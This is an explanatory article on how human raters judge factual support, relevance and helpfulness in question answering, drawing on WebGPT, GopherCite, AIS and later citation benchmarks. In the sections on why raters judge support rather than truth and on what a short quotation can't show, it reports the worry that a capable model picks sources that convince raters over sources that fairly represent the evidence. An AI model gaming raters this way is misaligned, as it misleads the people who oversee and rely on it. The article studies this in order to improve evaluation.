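# How Human Raters Judge Factual Support, Relevance and Helpfulness in Question Answering

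## How a rater compares two answers

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in text from the web. This teaches it grammar and many facts, but not which answers people prefer. Developers then pay people, known as raters, to choose the better of two answers to the same question, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones raters choose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' choices supply the reward, so a trained model's answers depend heavily on the instructions developers wrote for the raters.

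A question such as who wrote *Middlemarch* hardly needs a human rater, because a program can check the reply against an answer key. Long-form question answering has no such key, because the questions are open-ended, the answers run to a paragraph or more, and several quite different answers may all be good. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known set of such questions, drawn from about 270,000 threads on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where users ask for explanations in very simple language. Its answers average 130 words, compared with about three in SQuAD, an older reading-comprehension set, and about 45% of its questions ask why something is so.

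In an example from Fan and colleagues' dataset, a user asked how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The answer first corrects the question, explaining that jellyfish do have a rough nervous system, then adds that some live only a couple of hours and that they are over 95% water. The asker needed the correction but probably not the water content. A program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer cannot tell the two apart. The reference is also often not the only good answer, since 63% of the threads have at least one more answer that readers voted up. Even so, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) draws 10,444 training questions from the dataset.

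### From choices to a trained model

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran the whole process on ELI5 questions and described it in unusual detail in *WebGPT*. WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that searches the web through a text-only browser, copies out passages, and then writes an answer with numbered citations to them. To teach it to use the browser, the team had people answer about 6,000 questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Imitation alone is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates, so the rest of the process uses comparisons between answers.

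The developers generate two answers to the same question, using one model or different versions of it. A rater reads both and picks the better one or calls a tie. This judgment is called a comparison. After collecting thousands of comparisons, the developers train a reward model, a second language model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

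The last stage is to optimize against the reward model's score, commonly through reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The best version of WebGPT used best-of-64, and raters preferred its answers to single draws from the same model 68% of the time. This gain depends entirely on the reward model, which chooses among the 64 answers.

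Three other systems of the period used the same loop and gave raters different things to look at:

- InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI, is GPT-3 trained to follow instructions of every sort. Only about 15% of the prompts in its comparison data were questions to answer.
- GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built at DeepMind, gives a claim together with a verbatim quotation from a page that Google Search returned. The team went round the loop six times, four times on short factual questions and twice more on ELI5.
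- Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, also built at DeepMind, brings quoted evidence into conversation and adds 23 rules of conduct, such as not offering financial advice.

Besides ELI5, two question sets are common in this work. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page in which an annotator marked a short answer and a longer passage if the page contained them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions written so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, which includes "No comment", so a second score measures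 whether the answer is informative.

All four systems are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but researchers still collect human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a recent collection of human preference judgments. It also describes earlier collections, UltraFeedback and Nectar, that were annotated by GPT-4 instead of people.

### One comparison, step by step

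WebGPT's raters compared answers in seven steps, which are easier to follow with a real example. Nakano and colleagues print a randomly chosen ELI5 question about why people decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings, along with two answers that include references. WebGPT wrote one, and a person using the same browser wrote the other. In the training data, both answers usually came from models, but the team used the same procedure to test the model against people. The paper doesn't report how a rater judged this pair, so the marks suggested below are only what the instructions seem to require.

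The rater first judges the question alone. If it makes no sense or nobody should answer it, the rater flags it and skips everything else. The question about bad words passes easily.

In step two the rater reads the first answer and its references, and in step three rates how trustworthy the references are, counting only those the answer relies on. In this example, WebGPT's browser collected five passages from three web pages. The answer cites only two of the passages, both from a Vermont Public Radio page that draws on an interview with a professor of cognitive science, so the rater has only one source to rate.

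Step four is the laborious one. The rater goes through the answer and marks each claim, meaning each statement that one could check on its own, for how much support it has and how relevant it is. Take three claims from WebGPT's answer:

- Each bad word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. The radio passage has nearly the same sentence, and the point bears directly on the question.
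- Everyone has learned that some words do not belong in public. There is no citation, but a rater can accept this as common knowledge.
- People often say bad words when they feel strong emotions. The passage backs this up too. It explains when people swear, though, and the asker wanted to know why society disapproves, so the relevance mark should come out lower.

In step five, the rater repeats these checks for the second answer. Its human writer took a more historical approach, saying that courts presume harm from speech in cases of discrimination or sexual harassment, that there is little evidence that a word does harm by itself, and that two common insults have racist origins. Most of the answer follows the quoted passages closely, but one claim goes further than its source. The writer states that "savage" is not offensive as an adjective for acts of violence, but the only such use that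 the quoted passage approves is of a lion tearing an antelope apart. To notice this, a rater has to read the passage rather than just check that there is a citation, and then decide whether the lion example is enough to support a claim about violence in general.

In step six, the rater compares the two answers on separate criteria, each on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". The criteria are how much unsupported information each answer contains, how much irrelevant information it contains, how useful its information is at different levels of support, and how coherent it is.

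In step seven, the rater uses the same scale to rate which answer is more useful overall. The instructions encourage raters to use their own judgment and suggest a rough priority order that starts with unsupported information. The claim about "savage" may therefore count slightly against the human's answer. But WebGPT's answer does better at listing which words are bad than at explaining why people decided they were, and a rater could fairly hold that against it. Two careful raters might well disagree about which answer is more useful.

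For most of the project, the team required raters to complete every part of the procedure in one comparison out of ten, and only the overall rating in the other nine. Towards the end, it dropped the question flags because raters were overusing them, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison. Only the overall rating was used in training, so the other steps affected the reward model only if they changed that rating.

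### Who the raters were

The finished data set held 21,548 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the full set took roughly 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Nakano and colleagues knew that rating tasks are usually meant to be quick and repeatable, but they saw no straightforward way to break this one into much simpler pieces. They thought it was worth trying in future.

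Fifty-six contractors compared answers for WebGPT, ten from the freelance site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. The same pool wrote the demonstrations that taught the model to use the browser. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The team paid them by the hour rather than by the task, which removed one reason to rush, and checked each newcomer's work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. The five most active contractors supplied about half of all the data, so a good part of the "human preferences" in WebGPT are the preferences of five people.

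The researchers, who had written the instructions, completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose an answer and the other called a tie. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the task itself, since careless raters would probably have agreed with the researchers less often.

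The DeepMind teams asked raters for less in each comparison. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite's raters answer two yes-or-no questions about each answer, whether it was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and then say which answer they preferred. They put more emphasis on selecting raters, and only people whose preferences matched the researchers' own on 85% of a set of test items could contribute training data. They trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. To teach Sparrow when to search, Glaese and colleagues showed raters four candidate replies at once, two with evidence and two without, and had them pick the best. Each choice therefore also gave information about whether the reply needed evidence.

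### Why raters judge support and not truth

WebGPT's raters judged whether a claim was *supported*, meaning roughly that a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it up. None of the seven steps involved judging whether the claim was true, and the team did not require raters to do their own research.

The claim about harm in the second answer above shows why raters are asked to judge support rather than truth. According to that answer, little or no social-science data demonstrates that a word is harmful by itself. A rater checking whether this is true would have to know or research the psychological literature on offensive speech, and might still be unsure what "harmful by itself" means. Checking whether it is supported only requires reading one short passage from the Association for Psychological Science's website, which contains the same claim. Nakano and colleagues give this as their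 first reason, since arbitrary claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking one against a source is much easier. Their second reason is that the procedure for comparing a claim with a quotation can be made unambiguous. Raters who follow the same procedure agree more often, so the developers need fewer comparisons to learn the same thing.

The WebGPT team also had raters compare answers without references. The top-voted Reddit answers rarely cite anything, so the team removed the citations from WebGPT's answers before comparing the two. It hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions, asking them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious and warning them about subtle errors and fabrications. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. When the comparison was with human writers who gave references, raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56%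 of the time. The team considered this lower result more meaningful, partly because judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The team also notes that raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

Both DeepMind teams wanted to make answers easier for raters to check. Menick and colleagues preferred exact quotations to links because a rater can judge a few sentences faster than a whole web page. Glaese and colleagues displayed the evidence beside Sparrow's reply so that raters could verify the reply without doing their own research.

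This procedure makes ratings more consistent, but it can also make them less accurate. The human answer about bad words says that a racist comparison of Black people to apes goes back "hundreds of centuries", and the dictionary website it cites says exactly that. Taken literally, this would date the insult to at least 20,000 years ago; the website's writer presumably meant hundreds of years. A rater who trusts the site and follows the procedure would still mark the claim as supported.

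A slip like this is fairly harmless, but OpenAI raises a more serious worry in its short account of the project. A sufficiently capable model would pick sources that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. The company thought it already saw signs of this in 2021. It also admits that deciding whether a claim is "supported" involves several judgment calls, such as what makes a source reliable and which claims are obvious enough to need no source.

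The TruthfulQA results suggest that the reliability of sources matters a good deal. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than GPT-3's but well below the 94% that Lin and colleagues measured for a person with internet access. Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement over GPT-3 to a preference for reliable sources, which came partly from the search engine's filtering and partly from their instructions to raters. This preference did not always hold. When asked whether dreaming and wishing bring success, WebGPT answered that thought can make a wish come true. Menick and colleagues, who did nothing to screen out untrustworthy pages, found no improvement in truthfulness on the same questions, even though the quotations often supported GopherCite's answers well. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but the results are what one would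 expect if checking claims against sources helps only as far as the sources are reliable.

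## Judging whether a claim is supported

WebGPT's raters could accept a claim if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Other teams define support differently, and raters using different definitions can reach different verdicts even on very simple claims. For example, an answer about tides might mention, without a citation, that the Moon goes round the Earth. Almost everyone knows this, but a rater could mark it as supported under only some of the definitions.

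### Competing definitions

The sentence passes under WebGPT's rule because it is common knowledge. GopherCite's rule is stricter. Menick and colleagues told raters that the evidence had to convince them that the whole answer was true, and that an answer was unsupported if they needed any extra information. A sentence without evidence therefore fails, even if the fact is well known.

GopherCite attaches a quotation to every answer, so raters never had to judge an answer without one, but in one case the quotation was incomplete. The question asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite correctly answered Castleford, and some raters may well have known this was right, since they all lived in the UK. They still marked the answer as plausible but unsupported, because the quotation covered only the rugby team and left out the river and the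 county. Raters who knew that an answer was false, however, had to reject it, no matter how convincing the quotation was.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposes a narrower definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The rater puts "according to" and the source in front of the claim and asks whether the resulting sentence is accurate. Formally, a claim *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The listener reads the claim as of a particular date, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

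The AIS test does not assess whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures. They also require the system to supply a source with each claim, so the sentence about the Moon fails because it came without one.

| Definition | A claim passes if | The rater's own knowledge | Reliability of the source | The Moon sentence, uncited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | a reliable reference or common knowledge backs it | can help, if the fact is common knowledge | raters judge it | passes |
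| GopherCite | the quotation alone convinces the rater that the whole answer is true | can only hurt | raters mostly assume it | fails |
| AIS | "according to the source" fits in front of it | needed only to understand the text | outside the test | fails |

The definitions also differ on false claims, such as the "hundreds of centuries" in one of the answers about bad words. That figure passes AIS because the cited website contains exactly those words, and it can pass WebGPT's rule too. A GopherCite rater who realised it was absurd would have to reject it.

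More recent evaluations differ in how they treat uncited facts. In 2024 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organises research competitions, ran one on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, counted every uncited sentence as having no support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, gives an uncited sentence zero only if a model grader decides that it needed a citation. The grader's instructions exempt introductions, transitions and summaries, but not well-known facts, so the Moon sentence would probably score zero there too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an evaluation of similar agents, also first checks whether a sentence needs a citation, but excludes the sentence if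 it doesn't.

A rule that fails every uncited sentence is easy to apply consistently, but it rewards a model for citing claims that no reader would question. WebGPT's rule is closer to how a good human writer uses citations. Its weakness is that each rater has to decide what is common knowledge, and a nurse and an accountant will judge that differently.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Whichever definition applies, the rater first has to work out what the claim is. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 years old. The rater can't check that sentence by itself and has to use the conversation to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be enough, because it leaves out when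 he was that age.

Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whether they could tell what an answer meant before seeing the source. People tend to overlook vagueness, especially when they can fill the gaps from a source, and the team found that hiding the source kept raters strict. If a rater couldn't tell what the answer meant, for instance because "the band" could refer to several bands, they didn't go on to check it against the source.

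Teams also differ in how much text their raters judge at once. WebGPT's raters marked individual claims and the TREC judges marked sentences, so both methods need a way to combine the marks for each answer. GopherCite and AIS treat the answer as one unit, which fails if any detail is unsupported.

The next step is to find the evidence. This was easy for GopherCite's raters, who saw a short quotation in a box beside the answer, with the title of the page but not its address. They were not supposed to search for anything else. The TREC judges had longer passages to read, typically 500 to 1,000 characters each, and a sentence could cite up to 20 of them. Checking every passage would have cost too much, so Thakur and colleagues had the judges read only the first one each sentence cited.

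Even with only one passage to read, the judges made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues reviewed a sample of disputed items and found that judges had sometimes missed clear support in the middle or near the end of the passage. In other cases, judges had rated a sentence as fully supported although the passage offered no support. The team suspects that these judges were relying on what they already knew about the topic. If so, they were applying something like WebGPT's common-knowledge rule in a task that didn't allow it.

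Evidence often implies a claim without stating it, so a rater who has the right passage may still need to make inferences. A passage that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25, but the rater has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder case, in which a passage lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater needs to know that these three films make up the whole trilogy, and has to assume that all three times are for the versions shown in cinemas, which the passage specifies only for the first. Raters differ in what they know and what they are willing to assume, so the team had five people judge each item and used the majority judgment.

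Raters may also have to judge whether the source itself is reliable. WebGPT's raters had rules for judging references, but Nakano and colleagues don't expect everyone to agree with those rules. GopherCite's standard instructions avoided the problem by telling raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. In a separate comparison with answers from Reddit, which linked to all kinds of pages, the team allowed raters to consider how reliable a page seemed from its title or address.

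Health researchers have more explicit checklists. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used two of them to audit the AI-written summaries that Google shows for health questions. Four criteria, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, are that a page should give its authors' credentials, cite references for its content, date that content, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. Two more, from a code for health websites, are that the page should have a qualified author or reviewer, or else a government or academic publisher, and that it should present itself as a supplement to seeing a doctor, not a replacement.

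These questions are concrete enough that a simple program matched human coders on 84% of judgments. On four of the six criteria, the pages cited in Google's summaries scored lower than the top ordinary search results. A checklist like this makes raters more consistent, but it only checks for signs that a page was prepared with care, such as a named author, a date and a list of references, and a page with all of these can still be wrong.

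Finally, raters decide how much support the evidence gives. In GopherCite and AIS, they answer yes or no. WebGPT's raters marked a level of support for each claim. The TREC judges chose between full support (1 point), where the passage backs everything in the sentence, partial support (0.5 points), where it backs only some of it, and no support (0 points).

The score depends heavily on how partial support is counted. When the TREC judges worked without seeing a model's suggestions, they marked 2,752 of 6,742 sentences as having full support, 1,652 as partial and 2,338 as none. If only full support counts, 41% of the sentences pass. If any support is enough, 65% do, and half credit for partial support gives a score of 53%. With a yes/no question, developers have to choose one of the first two figures. The question also hides what went wrong, since a sentence with one unsupported date gets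 the same "no" as one the model made up entirely.

Rashkin and colleagues chose yes/no questions anyway because they are much simpler for raters, though they accepted that some uses would need finer ratings. Partial support is hard to apply. One TREC answer claimed that as Taylor Swift matured, she became less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices. In the cited passage, an unnamed source describes her as "way less naive" after a break-up, which supports at most half of the claim. The human judge marked this as "no support", while GPT-4o, judging the same item, chose "partial support". Partial support seems fairer, because TREC reserves "no support" for passages that are completely irrelevant.

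Another sentence in the same answer claimed that Swift's relationship with John Mayer inspired her song "Dear John". Both judges rated it fully supported. The passage links the song to their break-up, but it also says that Swift refuses to admit the song is about him. AIS raters were supposed to reject claims that leave out important context, so a strict rater might have rejected this sentence.

### Supported but false

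Menick and colleagues measured how much support and truth can differ by collecting two sets of judgments on the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions. For one set, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether the answer was plausible and supported. For the other, raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether the answer was truthful and informative.

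Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Since 96.9% of the answers counted as informative, almost all of those that missed the second standard did so because they were not truthful. Gopher, the language model GopherCite is built on, gave no quotations and scored almost the same on truthfulness and informativeness combined, at 21.2%.

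In two such cases, raters marked GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the Wikipedia article on the drink, which mentions the slogan "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted the article on *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which that is a fireman's job.

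GopherCite's instructions require raters to reject an answer they know is false, so both answers should have failed. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed the problem. Applying the AIS rule on missing context might also have exposed it, because according to the Wikipedia article, Red Bull's slogan promises wings, which is different from the drink supplying them.

Menick and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that their training data didn't cover metaphor, satire or fiction, so these mistakes never came up when they checked the quality of the ratings. More attention to such cases would help, and they suggest finding them by red teaming, or deliberately looking for questions that make the system fail.

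The other explanation is the format, which requires a quotation to support every answer. Red Bull's slogan is easy to find, but probably no web page states that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, because nobody needs to be told. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because plenty of articles debunk the myth that we use only 10% of it. Menick and colleagues suggest also letting a model argue from common sense, which would restore some of the freedom that WebGPT's common-knowledge rule allows.

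The result shows that raters can approve the evidence for an answer they know to be false. The gap between 59.3% and 22.2% is not typical, though, because on most everyday questions a supported answer is much more likely to be true.

### What a short quotation can't show

A rater could spot the problem in the Red Bull case just by thinking about the answer, but some problems can't be detected from the answer and its quotation alone. For example, an answer might quote a study accurately but omit that several other teams failed to replicate it. The quotation supports the claim, so a rater who doesn't know the field has no reason to object.

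OpenAI thought it already saw an early sign of this cherry-picking in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. Nakano and colleagues ran a small test with ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. For instance, the believing question about the Moon landing was why the government faked it. WebGPT's answers seemed inaccurate more often when the question assumed the false belief was true.

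This evidence is weak because the test had only 60 questions, and the team calls the result no more than suggestive. The models also rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more often than smaller ones. But the worry that raters reward convincing evidence over fair evidence doesn't depend on this test.

Both teams suggest addressing this with debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One model presents evidence for a claim, a second model looks for evidence against it, and the rater sees both before deciding. In the study example, the opponent would quote the failed replications. A model trained this way should learn that one-sided quotations tend to lose the debate. Neither team reports trying it. The rater would also still have to decide which side's evidence is better, which could be difficult in a technical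 field.

To deal with unreliable sources, Menick and colleagues would rather help raters judge sources, either through debate or with models trained to assist the evaluation. They reject a list of approved websites because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list could cover every claim that people want to ask about. Nakano and colleagues suspect that WebGPT sometimes quoted bad sources on TruthfulQA because training on ELI5 questions had not prepared it for questions built around misconceptions. They propose training on deliberately misleading questions and paying close attention to how raters judge the sources.

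Contested claims are harder to judge because both sides of a dispute can usually be supported with quotations. An answer can present one view as settled, or report a majority opinion as fact, and still cite a good quotation. An opposing model could flag that the claim is disputed, but Menick and colleagues don't think this would be enough, and they call for research into the social side of the problem. They also point out that common ways of cleaning rating data can make the problem worse, because taking a majority vote erases the minority's opinion.

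Some true, undisputed claims can't be supported with a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Proving it from sources would require listing the occupations of every president. Debate works well for this kind of claim, because the opponent needs only one counterexample, and if it can't find one, the claim stands. Their other example is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". A single counterexample can't refute this claim, since it allows for many articles that do contain the word. Someone would have to count the articles, or at least check a random sample, and the team says only that such claims need stronger methods.

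GopherCite was also limited to one quotation per answer, but some claims need two or three pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them. WebGPT could cite several passages, so its raters could at least see the pieces together.

### How often citations hold up today

Several teams have since measured citation support in commercial products, including deep research tools, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) is a set of 100 research tasks for such tools, and part of its scoring checks whether the page behind each citation supports the claim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research produced about 111 useful citations per report, far more than any other system. But a smaller share of Google's and OpenAI's citations supported their claims than of Perplexity's. The number of citations is therefore a poor sign of how well a report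 is supported.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy on this benchmark of between 78% for OpenAI's tool and 94% for Claude with web search. It also cites a more recent test, DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO. That score is based on a list of criteria, not just the share of citations that are accurate, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the tools got worse.

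The same paper looks at a more basic failure, citing a page that doesn't exist. According to the paper, benchmarks of deep research tools check the quality of the report and whether the sources support the claims, but not whether the cited addresses are real.

Citation support looks considerably worse in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered about 3,600 health questions into Google and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They used a publicly available classifier, HallOumi, to check whether at least one of the pages cited for each statement supported it. On a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi agreed with human coders 81% of the time, and most of its mistakes came from being too strict. After correcting for these errors, the team estimates that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. In one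 failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

The 56.7% leaves out statements that had no citation. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements, and the team reports them separately. If the team had counted claims like the sentence about the Moon as unsupported, as *DEEPRUBRIC*'s grader would, the share of supported statements would have fallen by roughly 17 percentage points, to about 40%. Some of these uncited claims were presumably common knowledge, but the study doesn't separate them from the rest.

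The overviews were also more likely to cite no sources on questions where a poor answer could be dangerous, such as possible emergencies. On these questions, 17.6% of the overviews had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also compared support with accuracy, which GPT-4.1 graded using criteria that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points. Overviews whose statements had better support in their sources were no more accurate than the others, though errors by the classifier and the grader may be hiding a weak connection. Still, for these health questions, a rater who checked only the citations would have learned little about which overviews were medically correct.

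## Judging the whole answer: unsupported content, completeness and relevance

A rater who has checked every claim in an answer still has to judge the answer as a whole. Suppose someone asks why there are two high tides a day and gets two answers. The long one makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and the short one makes five, four of them supported. Two raters could agree about all 25 claims and still disagree about which answer has the bigger problem with unsupported content, because the long answer has more unsupported claims, but they make up a smaller share of its total.

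### Any, count or share

Under the strictest rule, an answer fails if any of its claims is unsupported. Both answers about tides fail, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. A rater who counts unsupported claims will prefer the short answer, which has one, to the long answer, which has two. But only 10% of the long answer's claims are unsupported, compared with 20% of the short answer's, so a rater who goes by percentage will prefer the long one.

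Each rule suits different readers. A nurse looking up how to give a drug can't use an answer with even one unsupported step. A teacher who plans to repeat the answer in class should care about the number of unsupported claims, because each is one more thing the teacher may get wrong. Someone who skims can use the share of claims that are unsupported to judge how far to trust a sentence picked at random.

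GopherCite's raters applied the "any" rule, since the evidence had to convince them that the whole answer was true. The rule matters little for a one-line answer with a claim or two, but a longer explanation contains more claims that could be unsupported. Menick and colleagues report that raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of Natural Questions and 67% of a set of ELI5 questions. The rule may explain part of that gap, although explanations are also harder to get right than names and dates.

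WebGPT's procedure is less clear. On one scale, raters compared the *amount* of unsupported information in the two answers, which could mean the count or the share. For the overall rating, they considered *whether* an answer contained unsupported information, which sounds like the "any" rule. Both answers about tides contain some, so this criterion, read literally, wouldn't separate them. Nakano and colleagues encouraged raters to use their judgment, so the reward model probably learned some mixture of the three rules that nobody had chosen.

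Automatic evaluations often use the percentage of an answer's claims that are factual. FActScore is one such measure, as *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) explains.

All three rules treat claims as equally important. This is misleading if the short answer's unsupported claim is its explanation of the second tide, while the long answer's two unsupported claims are a date and a place name. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes weighting claims by how relevant and important they are to the question. For example, if the explanation counted five times as much as any other claim, the supported share would be 92% for the long answer and 44% for the short one.

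### Citation recall and citation precision

The share rule is easy to turn into a formula that a program can compute, as Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) did in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* for ALCE, a benchmark with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ELI5. A system has to answer each question from a large collection of passages, mostly about 100 words long, and cite up to three of them for each sentence. A language model trained to recognise whether one text implies another checks the citations in place of a rater.

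Write φ(passages, *s*) for the checker's output, which is 1 if the passages, taken together, imply the statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, it doesn't support the statement alone, and the other citations support the statement without it.
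- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average of recall(*s*) over its statements, and its citation precision is the average of precision(*c*) over its citations.

A system might claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, citing one passage for his date of birth and another for the album's release date. Together the passages imply his age, so recall is 1. The claim needs both passages, so each citation has a precision of 1. If the system also cites a passage about the Beatles' haircuts, recall stays at 1, but that citation is irrelevant and the average precision for the sentence falls to two-thirds. If the system instead cited two encyclopaedias that both gave his age, both citations would count as precise. Gao and colleagues allow such repetition because human writers also cite extra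 sources for credibility, and readers may welcome them for critical claims such as medical advice.

The precision formula does not account for partial support, as the team acknowledges. If one passage states Harrison's age, a second passage that gives only his date of birth counts as irrelevant, even though it bears on the claim.

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support. The name is confusing because this is close to what other papers call factual precision, and it doesn't measure whether an answer is complete. If each claim in the answers about tides were a separate sentence, and only citations counted as support, the long answer would have a citation recall of 90% and the short one 80%.

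Researchers often combine the two scores into one, called F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can hide a difference that readers would notice. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations, and a smaller model then supplied its own citations for the same answers. Llama's citations had a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%, for an F1 of 59.7%. The smaller model's had a recall of 54.8% and a precision of 65.9%, for an F1 of 59.8%. Llama's citations left fewer sentences without full support, while the smaller model cited fewer useless passages. Gao and colleagues care more about recall, but F1 weights recall and precision equally.

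### Correct answers with poor evidence

A sentence with a poor citation scores 0 for citation recall even if it is true. In TREC's question-answering track of 2000, more than 20 years earlier, systems returned short answers, each with a document meant to support it. If an answer was correct but its document didn't support it, NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, counted the answer as wrong in a "strict" evaluation and as correct in a "lenient" one.

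GopherCite correctly answered "Castleford" but supported it with an incomplete quotation, so the answer would have failed the strict evaluation and passed the lenient one. The gap between a system's two scores therefore shows how often it gave a correct answer without good evidence.

A competition can publish both strict and lenient scores, but a developer training a model needs a single reward. Lenient scoring would let a model answer from memory and attach any document that looked related. It also requires judges who can recognise a correct answer without the evidence, a difficulty Nakano and colleagues wanted to avoid. Strict scoring encourages the model to find a page that supports its answer, but it also rejects some answers that would have helped the asker.

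NIST assigned each question and all its rewordings to one judge. This keeps verdicts consistent across systems, but it makes the result depend on one person's idea of adequate support. Menick and colleagues instead had three or six raters judge each of GopherCite's test answers and took a majority vote.

### On topic, but not an answer

A supported answer may not address the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quoted web page contains that sentence almost word for word, so raters marked the answer as supported. But the answer only restates what the asker wanted explained, and raters marked it as not plausible.

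Menick and colleagues called an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, whether or not it was likely to be true. Raters had to reject an answer if it was off-topic or incoherent, or if it was unclear whether it made sense as a reply.

"Plausible" combines several judgments that other procedures separate. For the question about tides, a rater might ask about four things:

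- Is the answer on topic? One that says the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea clearly is.
- Does it answer the core question? That the Moon pulls on the sea explains why there is a high tide, but not why there are two a day. For that, the answer has to explain why the water also bulges on the side facing away from the Moon.
- Does it add useful extras? The asker may be glad to learn that tides are larger around the new and full Moon, when the Sun's pull lines up with the Moon's.
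- Does it include irrelevant material? The dates of the Moon landings would be true and easy to support, but they don't help anyone understand tides.

WebGPT's raters judged separately whether the answer dealt with the core question, whether it had additional helpful information, and how much irrelevant information it contained. The instructions say that helpful information doesn't need to answer the question directly, so a rater shouldn't penalise the point about the new and full Moon just because nobody asked for it.

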